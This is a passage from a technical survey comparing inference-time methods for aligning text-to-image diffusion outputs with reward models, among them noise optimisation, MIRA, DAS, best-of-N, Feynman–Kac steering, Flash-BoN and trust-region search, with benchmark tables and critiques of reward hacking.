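*Performance Plateaus in Inference-Time Scaling for Text-to-Image Diffusion Without External Models* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2025) tests whether more computation helps methods of this kind. The researchers ran InitNO and two similar methods, CONFORM and Self-Cross guidance, with between 10 and 300 evaluations of each method's internal score, and kept the best noise each time. GPT-4o then judged whether both objects were present, recognisable and separate. The figures below are InitNO's scores out of 100 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, over ten random seeds.

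| Prompts | No optimisation | 10 evaluations | 50 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two animals | 52.6 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 82.2 |
| An animal and an object | 65.7 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 80.7 |
| Two objects | 55.5 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
| Two similar subjects | 56.1 | 69.0 | 71.4 | 73.0 |

Improving a single noise ten times, which takes ten evaluations, gave most of the benefit. Thirty times as much computation added between 0.6 and 4 points. Using the extra computation for more updates per noise didn't help.

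On the two-animal prompts, running Self-Cross guidance after InitNO scored 86.4 with the same image model and only ten evaluations, so the model itself was not the limit. Choi and colleagues conclude that the internal scores don't fully capture whether the picture matches the prompt. Once every requested object has a strong, separate patch of attention, a still lower internal score seems to be a poor guide to the result. Their tests cover only methods without an external reward model, so they don't show that ReNO would level off as early.

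### CARINOX: several starting noises and better rewards

The result of gradient ascent depends on where it starts, so ReNO can get stuck with noise that never leads to a correct picture. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) starts from five random noises, improves each for 50 iterations and keeps the picture with the highest total reward.

CARINOX also changed the rewards, choosing HPS, ImageReward and two question-based scorers, VQAScore and DA-Score, after comparing 12 scorers with human ratings. The gradients of these rewards differ greatly in size, averaging 39 for VQAScore and 2.4 for HPS at the first iteration. CARINOX therefore limits each gradient separately before adding them. Without those limits, a prompt for a black dog and a brown cat produced waxy, misshapen animals in the right colours.

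CARINO is the same method with a single starting noise, so its results show the effect of the new rewards without the extra starts. All results here are for SD-Turbo.

| Method | Generator calls | Human rating (0–1) | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 1 | 0.46 | 0.387 | 0.49 |
| ReNO | 50 | 0.62 | 0.515 | 0.62 |
| CARINO | 50 | 0.67 | 0.554 | 0.62 |
| CARINOX, two noises × 25 iterations | 50 | – | 0.551 | – |
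| CARINOX, five noises × 50 iterations | 250 | 0.75 | 0.573 | 0.65 |

Seven students rated faithfulness on 200 prompts without knowing which method had made each picture. Their ratings support both changes. The rise from 0.67 to 0.75, which came from the extra starting noises, is larger than expected from the automatic scores.

With the same 50 calls, though, two starting noises did no better than one. Several starts help only with extra computation, and Kasaei and colleagues found that the benefit levels off at about five noises and 50 iterations. The new rewards' advantage on T2I-CompBench++ is also less certain than it looks, because Kasaei and colleagues chose the rewards using human ratings from that benchmark. On GenEval, CARINO only matches ReNO, and its counting score is lower (0.53 against 0.60).

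The equal-computation test leaves out the simplest alternative, generating 50 images from random noise and keeping the one that scores highest on these rewards. For a one-step model, this would be faster than 50 gradient updates because it needs no backward pass.

CARINOX takes 60 seconds and 33 GB of memory per picture on SD-Turbo, against 20 seconds and 15 GB for ReNO. Both methods also make the pictures less realistic. The standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, rose from 8.1 for plain SD-Turbo to 10.1 with ReNO and 12.9 with CARINOX. The increase with CARINOX is about 60%, though Kasaei and colleagues call the degradation minimal. Their human raters scored only whether the pictures matched the prompts.

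## Keeping noise optimisation from exploiting the reward: MIRA

ReNO and CARINOX made pictures less realistic as their scores rose. Noise optimisation can go much further, producing pictures that score extremely well but that few people would choose. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) lists ReNO's approach among several that suffer from reward hacking.

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows that DNO can exploit the reward even with its noise penalty on. With "generate an image of a fly" as the prompt and the aesthetic score as the reward, DNO produced a picture that scored very well but did not show a fly. Over 50 updates, its pictures tended to drift toward excess contrast and saturation, with unnatural textures and less detail. When the reward was darkness, DNO turned the picture almost black and lost the white cat described in the prompt.

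### Why an optimiser finds the flaws

A reward model's score is roughly how people would rate the picture plus an error. The optimiser follows the gradient of this score, so it raises the error as readily as the quality. For example, if people usually chose the more vivid of two pictures in the training data, the reward model may learn that more colour is better, even if the data included no pictures so saturated that people rejected them. An optimiser with 800,000 adjustable numbers can make such a picture, and the score will keep rising because nobody corrects the reward model during optimisation.

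Generating many pictures and keeping the best is less prone to reward hacking, because every candidate is something the image model would draw anyway. According to Zhai and colleagues, noise optimisation can reach rare high-scoring pictures that random draws would miss, but the same freedom makes hacking easier.

### What Proposition 1 proves

Zhai and colleagues argue that penalties on the noise can't solve this. Their Proposition 1 is that two noises can be close together without giving similar distributions of images. The proof replaces the image model with a chain of single numbers, x_{t−1} = θx_t + ε_t, which starts from the noise z and adds fresh noise of variance σ² at each of T steps. For two starting values, the KL divergence between the results is

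KL = [θ^{2T}(θ² − 1) / (2σ²(θ^{2T} − 1))] · (z₁ − z₂)²

With T = 50 and σ = 1, the factor in brackets is 0.105 for θ = 1.1 and 49.5 for θ = 10. Two noises 0.1 apart therefore diverge by about 0.001 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Since θ stands for the network's weights and could be any size, no single limit on the distance between noises guarantees similar images for every model.

But a frozen model has fixed weights, and for any given θ the formula makes the divergence a fixed multiple of the squared distance between the noises, so it shrinks to zero as they approach each other. A tight enough limit on that distance would keep the divergence small in this example, though it might also keep the reward from rising much. Real denoising isn't linear, and Zhai and colleagues show that tiny changes in the noise can produce markedly different pictures.

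The proposition also has little to do with the penalties in DNO and ReNO, because neither measures distance from the original noise. DNO's penalty checks whether the noise still has Gaussian statistics, and ReNO's checks its length. Two independent noise draws for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would normally satisfy both penalties despite being about 181 apart, and they would give two different but acceptable pictures. The hacked pictures that DNO produced with its penalty on are much better evidence that the penalty isn't enough.

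### How MIRA penalises drift

MIRA keeps the frozen model and the gradient search but tries to limit how far the images move. Its ideal loss, which the optimiser minimises, is

−r(x_0, c) + β · KL[p(x_0|z, c) ‖ p(x_0|z_0, c)]

where z_0 is now the original noise, z the current one and x_0 the finished picture. Nobody can compute this divergence directly for images, so Zhai and colleagues replace it in three moves:

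1. The divergence between finished pictures is never larger than the divergence between whole denoising paths, so they use the paths as an upper bound.
2. With a sampler that adds noise, each step is a draw from a Gaussian. The log-probability of a path is then, up to a constant, minus a sum of squared distances between each latent and its predicted mean.
3. They rewrite those distances using s, the gradient of the log-density of the latent (confusingly, its usual name is the "score"). A diffusion model supplies an estimate of s, which is its noise prediction rescaled.

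The stand-in for the divergence, with a factor of ½ absorbed into β, is the expected value of

Σ_t σ_t² ( ‖s(x_t|z_0, c)‖² − ‖s(x_t|z, c)‖² )

The algorithm computes it while generating:

1. Generate a picture from z_0 and add up σ_t²‖s‖² over the steps. Call the total S_0.
2. Generate a picture from the current z, add up the same quantity as S, and get the picture's reward.
3. Compute the loss −r + β(S_0 − S).
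4. Backpropagate, update the noise and return to step 2, for 50 rounds.

This adds only one extra generation and a running total to ordinary noise optimisation. β varies with the reward, from 0.2 for the aesthetic score to 1 for brightness.

S_0 − S is only a loose stand-in for the KL divergence. S_0 is a constant, so it drops out of the gradient, and the optimiser never compares the new picture with the old one. The penalty only discourages a small S. Unlike a real KL divergence, S_0 − S can be negative, and it could be zero for two completely different pictures. Following DNO, the experiments also optimise the noise added at every step. Once all of that noise is fixed, there is only one possible picture, so there are no longer two distributions to compare. Zhai and colleagues leave a formal analysis of how tight the approximation is to future work, so the case for MIRA rests on its experimental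 results for now.

#### Rewards without gradients

MIRA-DPO handles rewards that return only a number. It borrows its loss from direct preference optimisation:

1. Start from two noises and generate a picture from each.
2. Use the reward to decide which picture wins.
3. For each noise, compute the stand-in D, which is S_0 − S measured from that noise's own starting point.
4. Minimise −log σ(β(D_winner − D_loser)), where σ is the logistic function, and update both noises.
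5. Repeat, then return the winning noise.

The reward is used only to pick the winning picture. The gradient comes from the image model alone, so it carries no information about which changes would raise a picture's score. Minimising this loss also raises D for the winner, although MIRA's ordinary loss is meant to keep D low. The test was to make pictures that compress into small files. DNO turned a blue pig and a yellow rabbit into nearly blank images, while MIRA-DPO made the files smaller and kept the animals recognisable. These examples are encouraging, but they are not enough evidence for a method with such an odd objective.

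### What MIRA gained

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 denoising steps and 45 animal prompts. Each reward column below comes from a separate optimisation. The CLIPScores (multiplied by 100) were measured on the images optimised for the aesthetic score, and the times are for one A100 GPU.

| Method | Minutes per picture | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
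| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.04 | 5.37 | 0.278 | 20.39 | – |
| Best of 50 pictures | 1.64 | 6.11 | 0.321 | 21.37 | 24.07 |
| DNO | 5 | 9.04 | 0.287 | 25.57 | 22.96 |
| MIRA | 5 | 5.65 | 0.285 | 21.16 | 25.96 |

MIRA's images matched the prompt better than DNO's but kept almost none of DNO's gain in aesthetic score. However, generating 50 images and keeping the best gave higher values than MIRA on all three preference scores in a third of the time. MIRA's search helps more clearly with rewards on which random images rarely score well. On brightness, it reached 0.81, compared with 0.11 for the best of 50.

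There is good evidence that MIRA's pictures stay closer to the original model's than DNO's do. CMMD measures the distance between two sets of images and plays no part in the optimisation. By this measure, MIRA's pictures were 0.063 from a reference set of 900 ordinary pictures, while DNO's were 0.281. Zhai and colleagues also report that the stand-in divergence stayed near zero for MIRA and grew for DNO, but this is weaker evidence because MIRA optimises that quantity.

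In a study with 100 volunteers and 50 images, people preferred MIRA to DNO 80.3% of the time when both optimised the aesthetic score. With HPSv2 as the reward, they preferred MIRA to DNO 55.8% of the time on SDXL and to ReNO 63.4% of the time on SDXL-Turbo. The first preference is large, and the volunteers were asked to balance looks and faithfulness as they saw fit, so reward hacking made DNO's images worse in a way people care about.

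Zhai and colleagues do not compare MIRA with DNO stopped early, which is the comparison that would settle MIRA's value. They acknowledge that stopping early also keeps pictures faithful but yields a lower reward. DNO must pass through an aesthetic score of 5.65 on its way to 9.04, and if its pictures at that point were as good as MIRA's, stopping there would be a simpler remedy. The volunteers also did not compare MIRA with the unoptimised model.

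GPT-4o did make that comparison, preferring MIRA to plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60% of the animal prompts but preferring DNO on only 42%. With 45 prompts, 60% is 27 wins, which could easily be luck. GPT-4o also had instructions to prefer soft, natural lighting and to avoid overly vibrant colours, extreme sharpening and oversaturation. DNO produces these faults, so GPT-4o's 80% preference for MIRA over DNO, unlike the human result, partly reflects the instructions.

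### Checking with a second reward model

Many papers test for reward hacking by optimising one reward model and scoring the pictures with another. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024), for example, trained on the aesthetic score, PickScore or HPSv2 and held back ImageReward for evaluation. If the held-out score falls while the target score rises, that suggests reward hacking. A rise in both is harder to interpret, because the two models may make the same mistakes.

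Suppose the target score is the sum of real quality, a bias it shares with the held-out model and a bias of its own, all independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Among pictures scoring one point above average on the target, real quality is 0.5 points above average and each bias is 0.25 points above. The held-out score contains the quality and the shared bias, so it is 0.75 points above average. This shows that part of the gain was spurious, but still overstates the real improvement by half.

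Shared biases are likely in practice. PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and the MIRA tests use the same network size for both. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined widely used rewards for aesthetics, human preference and match to the text, and found that all fail to penalise structural artefacts. Swapping one of these rewards for another would not reveal the artefacts, so the researchers built a separate detector for them.

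The models differ in other ways. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of filling in missing parts of pictures, reports that PickScore favours dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours, unlike HPSv2. Scoring pictures with one model can therefore reveal some of the excesses that come from optimising the other, and combining several rewards partly cancels their biases. A held-out reward is useful for detecting gross reward hacking, but human ratings are a better measure of how much the pictures have improved, which a held-out reward measures poorly.

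### Sampling instead of maximising: DAS

MIRA still tries to maximise the reward minus a penalty. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, instead try to sample images from the reward-tilted distribution, p(x|c)·exp(r/β)/Z. This distribution includes the frozen model's own probability, p(x|c), as a factor, so an image the model would essentially never generate should stay rare even if it scores well.

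Their method, DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling), denoises several latents side by side. These are called particles, and the default is 16. At each of 100 steps, the program does the following:

1. Denoise each particle with fresh noise, shifting the result slightly along the gradient of the predicted reward. The prediction r̂ is the reward of the finished picture as the model currently estimates it.
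2. Give each particle the weight
   w = [p(x_{t−1}|x_t) · exp(λ_{t−1} r̂(x_{t−1})/β)] / [m(x_{t−1}|x_t) · exp(λ_t r̂(x_t)/β)]
   where p is the frozen model's probability of that move and m is its probability under the shifted rule.
3. When the weights become too uneven, resample the particles in proportion to them, which copies the strong ones and drops the weak ones.

The ratio p/m corrects for the shift, so a particle gains less from a move the frozen model would have been unlikely to make. The factor λ rises from 0 to 1 over about 90 steps. This tempering keeps the reward's influence weak early on, when predictions of the finished picture are poor. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that DAS is an earlier particle method, twisted diffusion sampling, with tempering added.

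Kim, Kim and Park prove that the results converge to the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows. They also claim that DAS avoids over-optimisation by sampling from this distribution directly. Their settings make that explanation doubtful, because the distribution itself is close to plain maximisation of the reward over whatever the model can draw. For the aesthetic score they use β = 0.01, so a picture that scores 0.1 points higher has its weight multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000. Suppose an oversaturated picture is a million times less likely than an ordinary one but scores 0.2 points higher. Its weight is multiplied by about 485 million relative to the ordinary picture's, so an exact sampler would produce it about 485 times as often.

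Their ablation supports this reading. Without tempering, the sampler over-optimised the aesthetic score even with 32 particles, and ImageReward was low. With tempering, four or eight particles were enough to make both scores high. Both samplers have the same final target, so the target alone can't prevent hacking. However, the untempered sampler may have been far from that target, in which case its failure is weak evidence about the target itself. The gradual search and the limited number of particles probably prevent much of the hacking.

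Users also still have to choose β, the penalty strength. *DeRaDiff* describes the trade-off for fine-tuning, where too strong a penalty limits alignment and too weak a penalty allows reward hacking. But DAS makes it quick to try several values, because nothing needs retraining.

In practice, DAS does well on held-out scores. One experiment compared it with SEIKO, which fine-tunes the image model. The experiment allowed only 1,024 queries to the aesthetic scorer, and each method learned an approximation of the scorer from the scores it returned.

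| Method | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 (held out) | ImageReward (held out) | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO-UCB | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| DAS-UCB | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.66 |

At nearly the same aesthetic score, the ImageReward gap of 1.56 corresponds to people preferring the DAS picture about 83% of the time. Shared bias could hardly explain such a large difference, so DAS clearly avoided much of the damage from this kind of fine-tuning. In another test, with PickScore as the target, both PickScore and the held-out HPSv2 rose with more computation, and DAS beat best-of-N on both. That result is weaker evidence because the two scorers are so similar. To check agreement with human preferences, Kim, Kim and Park show example pictures for six kinds of prompt.

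DAS can still favour looks over following the prompt. With a reward that combined the aesthetic score and CLIPScore, the dog in the prompt "classic cars on a city street with people and a dog" appeared consistently only when the aesthetic score had less than 90% of the weight.

Zhai and colleagues compared MIRA with an eight-particle version of DAS, giving both the same time per picture. When the reward was the aesthetic score, DAS won on 28 of the 45 animal prompts (62%) with GPT-4o as the judge, even though GPT-4o had been instructed to penalise oversaturation. MIRA won 78% of the comparisons when the reward was darkness and 80% when it was brightness, and it used 9 GB of memory, compared with 24 GB for DAS. DAS was probably the better method for the aesthetic score, the only reward in this test designed to predict what people like, but its margin was small.

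## Generating many images and keeping the best: best-of-N and Flash-BoN

In the MIRA tests, generating 50 images and keeping the best one gave higher preference scores than MIRA in a third of the time. This method, called best-of-N, generates N images from the same prompt, each from a different random starting noise, and returns the one a scoring model rates highest. It needs no gradients or access to the latents, so it also works on closed systems.

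### How often one of N pictures is right

Suppose each picture independently has a probability p of being correct, and the picker never makes a mistake. Best-of-N then fails only if all N pictures are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^N. Its success rate is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

| N | p = 0.4 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1% |
| 4 | 87% | 4% |
| 16 | 99.97% | 15% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 47% |
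| 256 | almost 100% | 92% |

Best-of-N works very well when the model gets a prompt right fairly often. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a 90% chance of getting at least one correct image takes 230 images, and if it never succeeds, no N is large enough.

Average success rates can be misleading. If a model succeeds 79% of the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the other half, its average success rate is 40%, but best-of-16 succeeds on only 57% of prompts. The formula gives an upper limit, because real pickers make mistakes. A picker that chose at random would leave the success rate at p.

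### How far it moves the output

Best-of-N returns a picture with a score of s or less only if all N pictures score s or less. If F is the share of the model's pictures that score no higher than picture x, and F⁻ is the share that score strictly lower, best-of-N returns x with probability F^N − (F⁻)^N. (This assumes that no two different pictures have the same score.) In the stop sign example from the start of the report, the reward model scored the striking sunset highest even though only the plain photo had the four signs in the prompt:

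| N | Blurry street, two signs | Plain photo, four signs | Striking sunset, three signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 4 | 13% | 53% | 34% |
| 16 | 0.03% | 19% | 81% |

Picking the highest-scoring of four images makes a correct result more likely than generating a single image, but picking from 16 makes it less likely. Best-of-N can therefore exploit a flawed reward too.

There is a limit to how far it can go, however. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the KL divergence between best-of-N's output and the original model's is at most

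log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In the stop sign example the true divergence at N = 16 is 1.62 nats, so the formula is an approximation, though earlier papers had treated it as exact. It is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice, which is normal for images.

A divergence of 1.84 nats means that best-of-16 makes the pictures it returns about 6.3 times as likely as before, on a geometric average. No single picture can become more than 16 times as likely, so a grotesque picture that the model draws once in a million attempts will remain very rare, however highly the reward model scores it. Gradient-based noise optimisation has no such guarantee. But the limit on best-of-16 doesn't ensure that better pictures become more likely, and in the example the probability of the wrong picture still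 rose from 10% to 81%.

The bound also shows why returns diminish, since quadrupling N raises it by less than 1.4 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the picker scores the best-of-N output above a single ordinary one at most N/(N + 1) of the time. This limit is 94% for N = 16, so increasing N further can raise it by less than 6 percentage points.

### Random, zero-order and path search

Best-of-N learns nothing from one picture that could help it choose the next noise. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, call it random search and compare it with two methods that use earlier scores:

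- **Zero-order search** starts from a random noise and tries a few neighbours at a fixed distance from it. It finishes a picture from each, moves to the neighbour with the best score and repeats.
- **Path search** denoises several latents partway and makes copies with some noise added back. It denoises these slightly further than before, scores the model's estimates of the finished pictures and keeps the best. It repeats this until the pictures are complete.

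They tested all three on FLUX.1-dev with the 200 prompts of DrawBench. Each search had 2,880 calls to the image model, enough for 96 pictures at 30 steps each. Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the results from 0 to 100 on five criteria, including accuracy and visual quality. The "ensemble" picker averages each picture's rank under the other three scorers.

| Picker | Grade, random search | Grade, zero-order search | Grade, path search |
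|---|---|---|---|
| None (one picture) | 84.29 | – | – |
| Aesthetic score | 86.04 | 85.90 | 85.86 |
| CLIPScore | 86.15 | 85.48 | 85.45 |
| ImageReward | 87.09 | 86.22 | 86.33 |
| Ensemble | 88.18 | 87.25 | 86.84 |

Random search got the highest grade with every picker, though the runner-up varied. Ma and colleagues say it led because it searches more broadly, while the other methods use much of their compute to improve mediocre starting points. The picker mattered more than the search method, and the best picker depended on the task. On T2I-CompBench, which tests only whether the picture matches the prompt, ImageReward beat the ensemble in all six categories. Choosing by aesthetic score lowered the texture result from 0.629 to 0.583, while choosing by ImageReward raised it to 0.736.

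Selecting images for one score also slightly lowered another. With random search, selecting for aesthetic score lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69, and selecting for CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 5.68.

Search can also compensate for a smaller model. With search using the ensemble, the much smaller PixArt-Σ got a grade of 85.62, compared with 84.29 for FLUX without search, and used about a tenth of the computation that FLUX needs for one picture. Nobody checked these grades against human judgements.

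### Feynman–Kac steering

Best-of-N finishes every picture, including those that already look hopeless halfway through. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, drop weak candidates early and use the freed computation for copies of the strong ones. Their method, Feynman–Kac (FK) steering, takes its name from a formula in probability theory. With the main settings it works like this:

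1. Start four pictures, or particles, from different noises.
2. After every 20 of the 100 denoising steps, estimate each finished picture and score the estimate with ImageReward.
3. Give each particle the weight exp(10m), where m is its highest score so far.
4. Draw four particles from the current four, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
5. Continue denoising with fresh noise at each step, which makes the copies diverge. At the end, return the picture with the highest score.

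The weights at the last step include a correction that makes the product of each particle's weights equal exp(10r), where r is the final reward. The output therefore approaches the reward-tilted distribution with β = 0.1 as the number of particles grows. DAS belongs to the same family but adds reward gradients and tempering.

A factor of 10 makes the selection strongly favor the highest-scoring particle. If the four particles have scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, their weights are 148, 20, 2.7 and 0.14. The first particle then has an 87% chance of filling each of the four places in the next group, so most of that group will be copies of it. In the tests with SDXL, steering cut the measured diversity of the four pictures from 0.248 to 0.071.

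| Image model | Method | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One picture | 0.448 | 0.187 |
| | Best of 4 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| | FK steering, 4 particles | 0.546 | 0.898 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | One picture | 0.510 | 0.372 |
| | Best of 4 | 0.617 | 0.888 |
| | FK steering, 4 particles | 0.629 | 1.006 |
| SDXL | One picture | 0.557 | 0.871 |
| | Best of 4 | 0.635 | 1.236 |
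| | FK steering, 4 particles | 0.649 | 1.298 |

FK steering beat best-of-4 on both GenEval and ImageReward, but most of the gain came from generating four images and keeping the best. On SDXL, best-of-4 alone produced 85% of the improvement in GenEval. GenEval is the better evidence because ImageReward was also the reward being optimised, and steering added only one or two GenEval points over best-of-4.

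Singhal and colleagues emphasise that the smaller Stable Diffusion 2.1 with steering beats plain SDXL on GenEval in less time, 9.1 seconds against 11.5. However, the 9.1-second run used two GPUs. On one GPU it took 17.4 seconds, which is slower than plain SDXL. Steering added little to the time needed to generate four images, which rose from 15.6 to 17.4 seconds with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 42.3 to 43.5 seconds with SDXL.

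### Flash-BoN: cheaper candidates

*Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) makes rough drafts, picks one and finishes only that one. Each candidate takes less time, so the method can try more of them in the same total time. Guided search takes the opposite approach and checks candidates more often.

#### Making the drafts

Three shortcuts speed up the drafts:

- **Early stopping** leaves out the last denoising steps.
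- **Layer skipping** leaves out a few neighbouring layers of the network after the first few steps.
- **Activation proxies** replace a layer's output with a prediction based on its outputs at earlier steps. If one value was 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 at the last three computed steps, the latest increase is 0.3 and the increase has itself grown by 0.1. The formula adds the latest increase and half the growth, predicting 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 1.85.

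Badly chosen shortcuts produce drafts too poor to rank. Rawal and colleagues therefore search for good settings once per model, which takes two to four hours. The search tries 200 combinations on 120 prompts and chooses the fastest one whose drafts are similar enough to the normal images. Flash-BoN is training-free because it changes no weights, but it needs this calibration and access to the network's layers.

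For FLUX.1-dev, the chosen settings stop after 48 steps, skip five layers after the first 11 steps and run the full computation only every third step. The settings for the other two models stop after 49 steps. A normal run has 50 steps, so early stopping saves almost no computation, and most of the speedup comes from the predictions.

#### Picking and finishing

The picker is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM that scores each draft from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the prompt. These scores are too coarse to find a single winner. More than 80% of prompts had a tie for first place, and about 30% had at least 20 drafts sharing the top score. Flash-BoN therefore adds direct comparisons between drafts:

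1. Score every draft and keep the better half.
2. Convert the scores to Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which the winner of a comparison takes points from the loser.
3. Have the picker compare drafts with neighbouring ratings, with 1.5 comparisons per remaining draft, then keep the better half again.
4. Compare every remaining pair and choose the draft with the highest rating.
5. Return to that draft's saved latent and run the remaining steps without shortcuts.

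With 16 drafts, this takes 16 scores, 12 comparisons among the best eight and six among the best four. Comparing every pair from the start would take 120 comparisons. The last stage has only one or two of 50 steps left, so it can clean up the image but is unlikely to correct a wrong layout or a missing object.

#### The test on equal time

Rawal and colleagues gave each method up to 300 seconds per prompt on H200 GPUs, including generation, scoring and data transfer. They used FLUX.1-dev and two sizes of Wan 2.1, a video model that can also make still images. Besides best-of-N and zero-order search, they tested breadth-first and depth-first search, both from *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025). Breadth-first search copies and discards partly generated images, much as FK steering does. Depth-first search follows one image and returns to an earlier step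 when its score is too low.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the images, and the benchmarks' own scorers rated them. The figures below average the benchmark score over the 300 seconds, so a method scores higher if it finds good images early.

| Method | GenAI-Bench, Wan 1.3B | GenAI-Bench, Wan 14B | GenAI-Bench, FLUX | GenEval, Wan 1.3B | GenEval, Wan 14B | GenEval, FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order search | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
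| Depth-first search | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Breadth-first search | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Best-of-N | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Flash-BoN | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Plain best-of-N beat all three guided searches on both benchmarks with every model. It also beat them on a third benchmark, UniGenBench, where its narrowest lead was 0.53 to 0.52. Flash-BoN did better still, especially with the two larger models, which take longer to generate images.

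The drafts did not always produce most of the gain. On GenAI-Bench with the small Wan model, they raised the average from 0.645 to only 0.652, and the direct comparisons then raised it to 0.666. With FLUX, most of the gain came from the drafts, which raised the average from 0.594 to 0.664, and the comparisons then raised it to 0.680.

Flash-BoN even helped on the four-step FLUX.1-schnell, where it averaged 0.733, against 0.708 for best-of-N and 0.689 for ReNO. The earlier work on noise optimisation lacked this comparison between ReNO and simply generating more images, which scored higher here. However, the judge was VQAScore, which isn't among the rewards that ReNO normally optimises.

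#### Why counting model calls misleads

Many papers compare methods by the number of calls to the image model. This leaves out the time spent scoring, which can be longer than a denoising step. On the small Wan model, breadth-first search slightly outperformed best-of-N at the largest budgets when compared by number of calls, but best-of-N did better when both had equal time.

Suppose a denoising step takes 0.1 seconds and scoring a picture takes 1 second. With 50 steps and one score per picture, best-of-N takes 6 seconds per picture and makes 50 pictures in 300 seconds. A guided search that scores each picture ten times during denoising takes 15 seconds per picture and makes only 20 in the same time. Both methods use 50 calls to the diffusion model per picture, so comparing them by calls misses this difference. The guided pictures may be better on average, but the best of 50 ordinary ones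 can still beat the best of 20 guided ones.

Guided search also tends to make the candidates less varied. Breadth-first search often ended with eight nearly identical pictures, and if they all had the same wrong layout, more computation couldn't correct it. Across methods and models, the diversity of the candidates correlated with the final score (0.75). Xu and colleagues also found with ImageReward that early scores are unreliable, so a search may discard a good picture before its quality shows.

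The picker's speed matters for best-of-N too. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was so slow that it gave worse results than the 7B version within the same time limit, while the 3B version was fast but made poorer choices. Guided search loses less time when scoring is fast. Singhal and colleagues used ImageReward, a small model, only five times per picture, and FK steering took 3% to 12% longer than drawing four separate pictures. Rawal and colleagues did not test FK steering, so their result is mainly evidence against frequent scoring with a large picker.

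### Trust-region noise search

Trust-region search (TRS) also uses earlier scores to choose new noises, but it scores only finished pictures. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026) treats the image model and the reward model together as a black box that takes a noise and returns a score. The search needs no gradients or intermediate latents, but it does need control over the starting noise, which many closed systems don't offer.

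In the image tests, TRS made 400 pictures per prompt:

1. Draw 80 random noises, finish and score a picture from each, and keep the 15 best noises as centres.
2. Put a box around each centre. Its initial side length is 0.8, so each number in the noise can change by up to 0.4 in either direction.
3. Make 20 new noises by changing a random subset of the numbers in the centres, usually between 10% and 90% of them. Finish and score the pictures.
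4. Enlarge a box by half after three successes in a row, and shrink it by the same factor after three failures. A success is a new best score for that box.
5. Move the centres to the 15 best noises found so far and repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

Early on, the search covers many different layouts. As more of the best noises come from the same area, it uses more of its budget there. Moving the centres to the best noises across all boxes worked better than keeping each box separate. Changing too many numbers by too much leaves visible noise in the picture, so TRS changes fewer numbers when a box is large.

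Schweiger and colleagues tested TRS on DrawBench, giving each search about 20,000 calls to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The scores are for the best picture for each prompt. SDXL-Lightning, a faster model, used eight steps per picture. The score counts and times are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward.

| Method | ImageReward, SD 1.5 | HPSv2, SD 1.5 | ImageReward, SDXL-Lightning | Scores computed | Seconds per prompt |
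|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | −0.16 | 0.246 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Best of 400 | 1.44 | 0.302 | 1.54 | 400 | 208 |
| Zero-order search | 1.50 | 0.313 | 1.59 | 400 | 215 |
| FK steering | 1.48 | 0.301 | 1.55 | 2,400 | 234 |
| DAS | 1.51 | 0.306 | 1.61 | 2,400 | 379 |
| DTS* (tree search) | 1.59 | 0.303 | 1.62 | 503 | 925 |
| CMA-ES (evolutionary search) | 1.56 | 0.319 | 1.67 | 400 | 227 |
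| TRS | 1.62 | 0.322 | 1.66 | 400 | 227 |

TRS scored highest on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while CMA-ES, a standard optimiser, was slightly ahead on SDXL-Lightning. A version of TRS with fixed-size boxes scored 1.60 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so adapting their size added little. OC-Flow, which uses gradients to adjust the whole path from noise to picture, scored 0.42 in 335 seconds, far below best-of-N.

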